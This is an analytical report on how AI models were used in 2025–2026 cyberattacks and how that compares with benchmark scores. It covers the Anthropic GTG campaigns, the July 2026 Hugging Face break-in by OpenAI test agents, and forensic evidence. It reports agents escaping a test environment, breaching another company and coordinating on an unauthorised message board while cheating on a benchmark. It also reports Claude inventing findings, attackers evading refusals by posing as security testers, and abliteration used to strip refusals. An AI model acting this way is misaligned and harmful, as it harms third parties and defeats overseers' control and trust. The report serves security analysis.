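The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues goes beyond these verdicts and counts what attackers asked for. For each of the 832 banned accounts, the researchers summarized the activity and matched the techniques in the summary to ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 observations, or nearly 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. The 482 include sub-techniques, so the figure is higher than MITRE's count of 227 techniques for enterprise networks.

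| Activity | Share of accounts using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Injecting code into legitimate programs | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, and only 54 used it for lateral movement. Fairly few requests involved common methods of attacking cloud systems or the software that manages company logins.

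The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to how skilled or dangerous the people behind it were. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30, no more than some accounts that Anthropic considered low-risk. It stood out for its scaffold, which let Claude carry out one stage after another.

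Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* included some of Anthropic's results, based on 11 months of data that Anthropic provided. Anthropic's own study added a twelfth month. The two publications cover different but overlapping sets of accounts, so Verizon's figures do not independently confirm Anthropic's.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

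- **Threat, up to 35 points.** This covers how clear the person's malicious intent is, how skilled they are and how they try to avoid detection. Claude grades their technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points.** This covers how much the model could help with the harm requested. Accounts using coding agents or connecting their own software to the model get more points, because both make it easier to automate an attack.
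- **Impact, up to 30 points.** This covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Suppose someone with clear malicious intent uses Claude to build working malware, but investigators find no victim. That person's account might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying these scores would give a risk of zero, while Anthropic's method adds them and gives 60. The company wanted accounts like this to stand out so that it could act before anyone got hurt.

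The risk score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An account that never reached a victim can score higher than one that did, and Guru and colleagues state that the scores measure how concerning a case is. This seriously limits their use for checking capability scores against real attacks, because even a perfect match between a model's test results and its users' risk scores would not show that better test results lead to more successful attacks.

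Accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Some of this gap may come from the scoring method, since investigators probably give more impact points to someone who is already inside a victim's network.

### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

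The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months of the study to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is making attackers more dangerous, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection alone could raise the share of higher-risk accounts among those Anthropic catches. Suppose Anthropic catches 100 higher-risk accounts and 200 low-risk ones in the first half of the year, so a third are higher-risk. In the second half, attackers behave as before, but a new classifier catches two and a half times as many higher-risk accounts. Anthropic now catches 250 higher-risk accounts and 200 low-risk ones, and the higher-risk share rises to 56 percent. Detection would have to improve a great deal to explain the whole rise, but a smaller improvement could explain part of it.

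The researchers also found that requests had shifted towards work inside networks. The use of AI to find accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9 percent and its use to automate data theft by 6.2 percent. Capability development fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. The shift could be a real change in what attackers do, but a classifier that had become better at spotting live attacks would produce the same pattern. Anthropic could help separate the two explanations by running its latest detection methods on logs from the start of the study.

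More capable models are another possible cause. Anthropic released several during the year, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and scores rose steeply over the same period. But the published figures don't separate accounts by model. If they did, researchers could check whether attackers with higher-scoring models asked for more work inside networks.

### What attackers asked for and what cyber ranges test

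Cyber ranges mainly reward skills that few of the banned accounts used Claude for. Progress in The Last Ones depends heavily on lateral movement, and fewer than 7 percent of the accounts used AI for that. Evading defences was the most common tactic in Anthropic's study, but AISI's ranges do not reward it.

Google DeepMind's challenges from March 2025 were closer to what these attackers wanted to do. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on evading detection and developing malware, so its overall success rate understated how useful it might be for the most common kinds of misuse.

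Attackers' limited use of AI for lateral movement doesn't make ranges a bad test. They may have used it little because the models of the time were poor at it. The study ended in March 2026, just before AISI reported the first completion of the range The Last Ones. Many attackers may also have failed to get into a network, or already had other tools for lateral movement. If the models' poor performance was the main reason, lateral movement should become much more common in logs from after the summer of 2026, when several publicly released models could finish the range.

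Some misuse depends on skills that hacking tests don't measure. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The program's makers needed a model that could navigate a phone's menus, and a score for breaking into networks would have been a poor guide to that skill.

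### What usage logs miss

Usage logs are the most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI, according to the essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* But these logs do not cover open-weight models that attackers run themselves. The system behind November's automated attack used some open-weight models this way, so no provider's logs could have shown the whole operation.

According to the essay, attackers would probably move away from providers' services if open-weight models offered similar value for money, safeguards on closed models became too strict, or most attacks didn't need the best models. There are already signs of each. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones and cost less to run. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with very strict safeguards against hacking. OpenAI writes in its cybersecurity action plan that malicious groups can do real harm without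 the most advanced models.

Attackers could be using the highest-scoring open-weight models heavily without this appearing in any developer's figures. A fall in recorded misuse might therefore mean either that safeguards had stopped attackers or that attackers had switched to models nobody was monitoring.

Attackers can also divide their work among several providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes people, apparently in China, who seem to have used or tried to use models from both OpenAI and another American company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. If one company's model writes the malware, another's translates the phishing email and a third's sorts the stolen data, each company could truthfully report that it gave only limited help, even though the three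 together might have helped the attackers a great deal.

Even within one company's logs, the number of accounts can differ from the number of attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found people registering accounts automatically and moving from one to the next, partly to exploit free trials. Others hid by using services that resell access to models. Guru and colleagues call their 832 accounts "actors", but some may belong to the same people.

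Without logs, investigators have to infer AI use from what attackers leave behind. Google had high confidence that AI helped develop the zero-day exploit it reported in May, because the code had tutorial-style comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity rating. It did not believe the attackers had used Gemini, but did not identify the model they used. Clues like these can show that AI helped without identifying the model, which leaves no capability score to check. Attackers can also easily remove these clues once they know investigators look for them.

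### Why developers publish, and why critics are wary

Developers say that disclosure helps others defend themselves. OpenAI argues that what the most skilled groups try first may be an early sign of what many others will do later, and says it uses the lessons to improve its safeguards. Microsoft has committed to notifying other AI companies when it finds attackers using their services, so they can investigate. Anthropic says it used its study to update its classifiers and is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover attacks that AI agents coordinate.

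Critics point out that the companies control the evidence and benefit from how the public interprets it. The essay on visibility warns that model providers share findings only when it suits them. SecurityWeek describes Google as on both sides of the conflict, since it develops Gemini and also works to stop the attackers who misuse it. In November, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presented the new threat alongside Google AI Threat Defense, a security product that uses Gemini. Microsoft's 2024 report likewise mentioned its Copilot for Security.

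These interests can bias reports in different directions. Companies that sell security products gain if customers think attacks are becoming more dangerous, while companies that sell AI models would rather say that their own models gave attackers nothing new, as OpenAI did in October 2025. Google and Microsoft sell both, so it is hard to know whether to adjust their assessments of the threat up or down.

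Specific findings deserve more trust than general verdicts, particularly when outsiders can examine the same evidence. The security firm ESET had identified PROMPTSPY before Google published its analysis, and other researchers can study samples of the program. Google also had little to gain commercially from showing that the program relied on Gemini. By contrast, outsiders can't check whether 56 percent of the accounts in Anthropic's later sample posed a medium or higher risk, because only Anthropic has the logs.

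## Single intrusions compared with the scores of the models involved

The most direct way to check a capability score is to take a single intrusion, identify the model involved, and compare its actions with testers' earlier conclusions about it. Developers rarely publish enough information to do this. Anthropic has described several intrusions in detail without naming the version of Claude that the attackers used. The best-documented case, from July 2026, had no human attacker.

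### A data-extortion campaign in mid-2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and then threatened to release it. The campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for ways in, harvested credentials, helped the criminal move through networks and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

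Anthropic did not name the model, but it was most likely Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4, both released in May 2025. No tester had found that a model of that period could complete an intrusion alone, and this one did not have to, because a person directed the operation throughout. The case fits the test results, but it also shows how much a model can help an attacker before it can complete an attack alone.

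### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to Claude. Anthropic based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, faster than a person could type them. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

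This is good evidence that the attackers' software ran for long stretches without them. It is much weaker evidence for a particular percentage, because Anthropic does not define a unit of tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. People did only about 3 to 5 percent of the work in these examples by time, but their contribution was much more important than that share suggests, because they chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take.

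Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most hacking tests would miss this weakness, because the grader in a capture-the-flag challenge rejects a false flag and the model can carry on. In a real network, a false report wastes the attackers' time, and failed logins may alert the defenders.

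Anthropic says the attackers used Claude Code, which can run several models, but does not say which model they used. The candidates are Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably not involved, since Anthropic released it on 29 September, after spending ten days investigating the campaign and banning accounts. There was also no clear verdict that the campaign could refute, because Anthropic's safety policy at the time required it to keep assessing its models' hacking abilities but set no formal threshold for them.

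GTG-1002's scaffold made up for much of the weakness in long operations that Irregular, an outside tester, had found that autumn. The scaffold recorded the state of each attack, controlled when it moved to the next phase, and divided the work into small tasks for separate copies of Claude. Sonnet 4.5 could usually complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, so a slightly older model could plausibly have done much of GTG-1002's work if it got short tasks and could retry the ones it failed.

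The campaign fits the scores once the scaffold is taken into account, but this is a weak check. A handful of successes in about 30 targets would fit a wide range of scores, especially because nobody outside Anthropic knows how hard the group tried to break into each one.

### The missing technical evidence

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, who is British, soon objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other defenders can look for in their own networks. Beaumont also thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools the group used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could.

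Tentler's objection is weaker now because testers have since watched newer models carry out long attacks on simulated networks. The group also got past some of Claude's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. The missing indicators are a more lasting problem. Anthropic did not name the victims either, so outsiders cannot independently confirm the intrusions. Even a full list of indicators could show only that someone had attacked a network, and the usage logs would still be the only way to tell whether Claude or a person had chosen each step.

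Anthropic's first announcement said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error was large, and Anthropic had used the request rate to estimate Claude's autonomy. The corrected rate is still too fast for someone working by hand.

Later publications have only partly answered the critics. Guru and colleagues described the campaign's techniques in more detail, and Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes indicators for several newer operations. The campaign also has an entry in ATT&CK, but this is not independent confirmation because MITRE cites Anthropic's report for every technique listed.

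### Three operations from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about typical misuse. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but Anthropic does not identify the version used in each case. The possible versions include Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7.

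GTG-20006, an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AI helped at every stage, from reconnaissance to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while a person made each targeting decision.

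GTG-20006 also had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When the malware was detected, the agents rebuilt it and tried again until it passed. A middling score for evading detection matters much less when attackers can test their tools this way before using them. A 50 percent success rate would be a serious handicap for attackers who have only one chance. But if they can test five versions, each with an independent 50 percent chance of getting past a particular product, the chance that at least one gets through is about 97 percent.

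GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about fifty organisations. They broke into an education-technology company and a retailer, and they obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. They also ran AI agents around the clock to look for previously unknown software flaws (zero-days). The agents found several in a major security product, and the group confirmed them in its own lab. Another set of agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month.

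These results came from models below Anthropic's top tier. They support Epoch AI's suspicion that earlier models, given enough computing power, could have found many of the flaws credited to Claude Mythos Preview. They do not contradict Google's statement in September that it had seen no fully autonomous zero-day attack. GTG-10007 tried to attack government agencies that used the same kinds of equipment, but Anthropic does not report that GTG-10007's agents both discovered a new flaw and used it to break in.

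GTG-50029 was a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist ran Claude on stolen access keys, so other customers paid for this use. The hacktivist broke into the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list, and got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw that Claude had helped the hacktivist learn to exploit.

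That is a striking result for one person using a model that may not have been able to finish a test range. Opus 4.6, for instance, averaged only 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. But a model on the range works alone on a single network, while the hacktivist could concentrate on the weakest of 42 targets, help the agents when they got stuck, and benefit from any useful data found along the way.

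AISI did not conclude from Opus 4.6's incomplete attempts that the model could not help anyone break into a real organisation, and cases like this count heavily against that conclusion. Readers of range results should avoid it too, because an attacker can benefit from a model long before it can complete a range.

The AI's degree of autonomy is also a poor predictor of damage. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. AI made attacks cheaper and let one operator handle more victims, but the harm in each case also depended on other factors.

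### No recorded attacks with the strongest Claude models

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its more capable and more tightly restricted models. The record of misuse therefore doesn't include the models with the highest scores, which is an example of restriction of range.

The missing part of the score range is large. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 scored 48.6 percent on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks in spring 2026, while Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. If attackers' success rises slowly as scores increase to about 50 percent and steeply above that, an analyst who had only the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus cases would see an almost flat line and might conclude that scores have little to do with attackers' success.

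Including Fable and Mythos as models with zero attacks would be worse, because it would make the models with the highest scores look the safest. A college would make the same mistake if it recorded a first-year grade of zero for every applicant it rejected.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for the missing range. If *r* is the correlation between scores and outcomes in the visible part, and *u* is how many times more widely scores vary in the full group than in that part, the standard estimate for the full group is:

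*r*<sub>full</sub> = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

If the correlation is 0.3 in the visible part of the group and scores vary twice as widely in the full group, the estimated correlation for the full group is 0.53. The relation would then be fairly strong in the full group, although it is weak in the visible part.

The formula assumes that the same straight-line relation continues beyond the visible range, which is doubtful for hacking. If a model completes each step 80 percent of the time, an attack with ten necessary steps succeeds only 11 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it completes each step 95 percent of the time. A modest gain in skill can therefore cause a big jump in completed attacks. There is also no visible correlation to correct yet, because Anthropic does not say which model each attacker used.

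A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, so attackers' lack of interest does not explain the gap. At one point, the group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It obtained some companies' access keys but never the model. It is less clear how much the strict safeguards on Fable and Mythos discouraged other attackers, or whether some misuse went undetected.

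### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence about the highest-scoring models. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models left the test environment, reached the internet and searched for the answers.

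They guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its production systems, stole credentials, gained higher privileges, moved between groups of machines and copied private data. OpenAI found that they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from initial access to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

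People set up the test and its goal, but nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face or directed the attack. The attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the agents already had the correct answers but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had solved the tasks.

The evidence for this case is much better than for GTG-1002, because the victim published its own account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had already concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. When OpenAI later examined its agents' files, it found credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after identifying them as stolen.

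Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

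### What OpenAI had concluded before the break-in

Two models took part in the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol had published test results. The other model, which carried out most of the intrusion, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, rates Sol's hacking ability as High, one level below Critical. A model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI wrote that Sol could find flaws and parts of exploits but was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". An earlier preview of the card used the same wording, so OpenAI reached this verdict before the break-in.

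The results behind it were mixed. Sol solved 96.7 percent of OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks and finished The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts. It never finished Doing Life, a similar AISI range with more security measures, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used software, including browsers. It found promising flaws but did not turn any into a complete working attack.

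Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. In Irregular's later comparison with Astra, which used a larger set, Sol solved 34 of 226. Sol also completed seven of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, but succeeded in 28 percent of attempts. Irregular considered it unreliable at carrying out many kinds of attack from start to finish.

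Sol's part in the break-in fits quite well with the kind of partial success that the system card describes. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent repeated an exploit that another agent had already worked out and ran code on a Hugging Face machine, then tried and failed to get wider access. Other Sol agents used stolen credentials to copy small amounts of private data.

The research model carried out the main chain of attacks. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to Sol, with training that encouraged persistence and collaboration between agents. The model had no published score or verdict to check against the break-in. OpenAI was still measuring its hacking ability when the attack happened.

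Even so, OpenAI's statements from before and after the break-in are hard to reconcile. In August it wrote that agents working together could "successfully attack hardened production environments". Both statements may be true, since the July one was about Sol and the August one was about many agents, most of them running a different model. "Hardened" may also have meant different things, since a company's servers can have serious defences and still be easier to break into than a current web browser. But someone who read only the July statement would have had little warning that OpenAI's systems could break into another company within days.

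When it previewed GPT-5.6, OpenAI cautioned that benchmark thresholds could not capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Neither the card nor Irregular's assessment reports a test of many separate agents pooling their findings.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some safety experts thought the break-in showed that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. The case is reasonable for the agents as a group, since they planned the operation themselves and used several previously unknown flaws without human help. It is weaker for Sol, which mainly followed the other model. The published definition leaves open whether a group of agents should count as a model.

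### Did earlier benchmarks predict it?

On 22 July, Epoch AI argued that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised anyone. On several benchmarks, leading models had already found flaws in real software and turned them into working attacks. On ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview had once built an exploit more reliable than the best previous human attempt. Epoch AI also cited the AISI ranges and the zero-days Sol had found in Irregular's tests. Many of the test attacks combined several exploits, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Epoch AI conceded that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

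Arguments made after an event are prone to hindsight, because people tend to notice the evidence that pointed to the event and forget what pointed the other way. One safeguard is to check that the evidence was published beforehand, and the evidence Epoch AI cites passes this check. AISI reported the first completed range in April. The ExploitGym paper is dated 11 May, according to a software developer's account of the incident (Willison, 2026). The system card with Sol's results appeared two days before the models broke into Hugging Face.

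A harder check compares the intrusion with what experts concluded from these results at the time. OpenAI judged that Sol could not complete attacks on hardened targets, and Irregular called it unreliable. AISI thought Sol could attack small, weakly defended company networks if it already had access and someone directed it to attack. Hugging Face had a security team that detected the intrusion, and the models started without access to its network or instructions to attack it. None of these experts predicted such an event from the scores, though they were judging Sol and not the stronger model.

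Other benchmark results were low. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) lists the best ExploitGym scores from before the incident as 157 of 898 (17 percent) for Mythos Preview and 120 (13 percent) for GPT-5.5. Sol had solved about a tenth of the FrontierCyber challenges. If the models had failed to get into Hugging Face, commentators could have cited the same figures to explain why.

Low scores like these can be consistent with a successful attack if many agents try. Suppose an attack has three steps, and any one agent has a 10 percent chance of completing each. An agent working alone has a one in 1,000 chance of completing all three. If 50 agents each try once without communicating, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 percent. If all 50 try each step once and share their progress, so that one agent's success lets all of them move on to the next step, the chance rises to about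 98 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not.

OpenAI's August findings support this explanation. Agents from separate test runs exchanged discoveries, divided up the work and continued where others had stopped. OpenAI concluded that this made them far more capable than any one agent might have been alone. Epoch AI wrote its article before these findings came out.

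Epoch AI was right that the benchmarks had shown most of the necessary skills, but the results did not show how likely the whole attack was. The experts closest to those results had also described the models' abilities more cautiously. The break-in supports using benchmarks to identify what may be possible, but it is much weaker evidence that they can forecast when or how often an attack will happen.

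Testing before Sol's release had also given some warning about the models' conduct. AISI found that Sol tried to cheat in 12 percent of samples in AISI's hacking tests. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. These findings made an attempt to cheat on ExploitGym easier to foresee, but they gave little indication that the attempt would extend to another company's production systems.

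### Capability without adoption

When people use a model in an attack, their skill affects the outcome. If GTG-1002 had failed everywhere, the cause might have been a weak model, a bad scaffold or poor decisions by the operators. It is just as hard to tell how much of GTG-1002's few successes was due to Claude and how much to the operators.

This complication mostly does not apply to the Hugging Face incident, because no skilled human chose the targets or corrected the agents' mistakes. The outcome also did not depend on an attacker getting the models and deciding to use them. The result therefore shows what the models could do with their scaffold and computing power, including one model too restricted to appear in ordinary records of misuse. OpenAI (2026) similarly wrote in its first statement that the incident implied that the abilities AISI had measured also applied in the real world.

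However, the case does depend on how the models behaved. After the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A long period without similar break-ins would therefore not show that models had become less capable.

The conditions were also unusual. The agents most responsible used a very large amount of computing power, so an attacker with a small budget might not be able to repeat what they did, even with the same model. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents stuck on these tasks had a strong incentive to find another way to the answers.

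Researchers cannot work out a success rate from a single break-in, particularly as OpenAI also found various failed attempts that it did not count. To compare a success rate with test scores, they would need the number of attempts, the defences each one faced and the computing power used.

| Case | AI's share of the work | Model | Test evidence beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, mid-2025 | Helped at every stage, with a person directing | Not named; probably Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 | No test had shown a model completing an intrusion alone | Fits, but no exact score to match |
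| GTG-1002, September 2025 | 80–90% of tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | Not named; Sonnet 4, Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 | Models of the time handled short tasks well but lost track of long attacks | Fits if the scaffold made up for the weakness; little independent evidence |
| GTG-20006, reported September 2026 | Most routine work, with a person choosing targets | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus; version not given | Varies by version | Fits, but a weak check |
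| GTG-10007, reported September 2026 | Ran much of the search for new flaws; people took part in intrusions | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus; version not given | Varies by version | Suggests that models below the top tier can find new flaws |
| GTG-50029, spring 2026 | Agents did much of the work for one hacktivist | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus; version not given | Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones | Shows that a model can be useful to attackers without finishing a range |
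| Hugging Face, July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol | All of its part, which was small | Named | High but not Critical; finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts | Fits the published verdict on Sol alone |
| Hugging Face, July 2026: research model | Most of the intrusion, without human direction | Identified only as an internal model | None published | Cannot test a score, but refutes any claim that AI agents cannot break into a company unaided |

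## What outside investigations and public incident counts show

Outside investigators have no usage logs, but they can find attacks that no developer sees. Some of the traces they rely on are much better evidence of AI use than others.

### Signs of AI in code and behaviour

The style of an attacker's code is a fairly weak sign of AI use. In an intrusion on 3 June, someone logged in to a company's Windows server with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes how the security firm rebuilt the script from the server's logs. The script's title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggested to Huntress that the attacker had pasted error messages into a chatbot until the code ran. The attacker had also left in a placeholder server name. The script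 tried five ways to find the network's main server when one or two would have been enough, and it produced a neat web page summarising the data.

Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated". That is probably right, though human programmers also leave placeholders in their code, and the attacker could have copied the script from someone else. The finding has little bearing on capability scores because Huntress did not identify the model, and attackers were already getting basic programming help from AI in early 2024. The rest of the attack followed a pattern that Huntress had seen for years.

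Inferences from style can also be stated with more certainty as people repeat them. In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, Larsen (2026) wrote on behalf of Google's team that "we believe" AI had helped criminals develop the zero-day exploit reported in May, a judgement based partly on code style. *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents in the news, treats the exploit's AI origin as "confirmed" by the same kind of clue. A list of attacks compiled from such summaries would overstate the investigators' evidence.

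The pace and pattern of an attack can be more informative. In July, Hugging Face examined more than 17,000 recorded events from many temporary computing environments. Ordinary scanning software is also fast, so speed alone shows only that an attack is automated. Hugging Face correctly concluded from the wider pattern that AI agents were responsible, but it could not tell which model they used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI's announcement later identified the model.

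This is one of the few cases where outsiders can check such an inference. It doesn't show how often investigators are right, because nobody knows how many AI-run attacks they have mistaken for ordinary ones.

Investigators also need the tools and resources to analyse an attack. Hugging Face first tried using commercial models to analyse its logs, but they blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. With AI agents, the analysis took hours instead of days. A smaller victim might have given up before finding out that AI was involved.

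Some malicious programs contain much more direct evidence. LAMEHUG, for example, queries a language model during an attack to generate new code. Such a program normally has to specify which model to query, so investigators who obtain a copy can often identify the model. They still have to establish what the program did on victims' computers. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, attackers may also learn to fake or hide the behaviour that investigators associate with AI.

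### Files recovered from attackers' machines

The best outside evidence comes from attackers' own files. Coding agents save records on the machines where they run. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) explains that saved sessions show what a user asked the agent to do, and that configuration files can show which models it used and whether it could run commands without confirmation. An investigator who obtains these files may see nearly as much as the model's provider.

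Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, gained access to the private servers of someone who had attacked the Mexican government. It recovered the attacker's instructions to Claude Code and the agent's permissions file and project directory. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) reports that a single operator compromised nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and that researchers learned what had happened only from the recovered material. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026) reports that the attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit delayed its full report until 10 April to give the victims more time to respond.

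Anthropic's response supports Gambit's account of how the attacker used AI. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, says that Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved. The damage is more disputed. Gambit reported the theft of nearly 195 million taxpayer records, among other data, but SC Media, a trade publication, reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Officials may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, but an agent's files are also imperfect evidence of success, since Claude sometimes exaggerated its results in the GTG-1002 campaign. The stolen data or confirmation from the victims would be better evidence.

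Investigators can also use recovered files to identify a model more precisely than developers usually do. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who ran AI agents on a server owned by a friend of the researchers. The owner copied the attacker's working directory, which contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies. The sessions show that the attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and, to a limited extent, GPT-5.2-Codex.

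This case therefore allows an unusually direct comparison with test results. Opus 4.5 came out months before any model finished The Last Ones, yet it did much of the work for an attacker whom Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes as low-skilled. This is further evidence that a model can help break into real companies before it can complete a range alone. Researchers could also count the failed attempts in the sessions to get a rough success rate for a named model against real targets.

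The case also shows how a provider's own logs can be misleading. The attacker had stolen a software developer's copy of Claude Code in February, and both people had used it, so Anthropic's records for that account may have mixed website design with hacking. The agents seldom refused, because the attacker presented the work as an authorised security test. OALABS found only nine policy violations for Claude and one for OpenAI's Codex agent across the sessions.

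Refusals mattered much more in a campaign that the security firm Acronis uncovered. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to find or exploit flaws, and Chinese open-weight models refused as well. The operator fell back on local models modified by abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse. These models were less effective and short of computing power. They made mistakes, invented information and overwhelmed the operator with data. Because the operator had asked not to be bothered, the agents passed over a Honduran military base that they had classed as outside their task.

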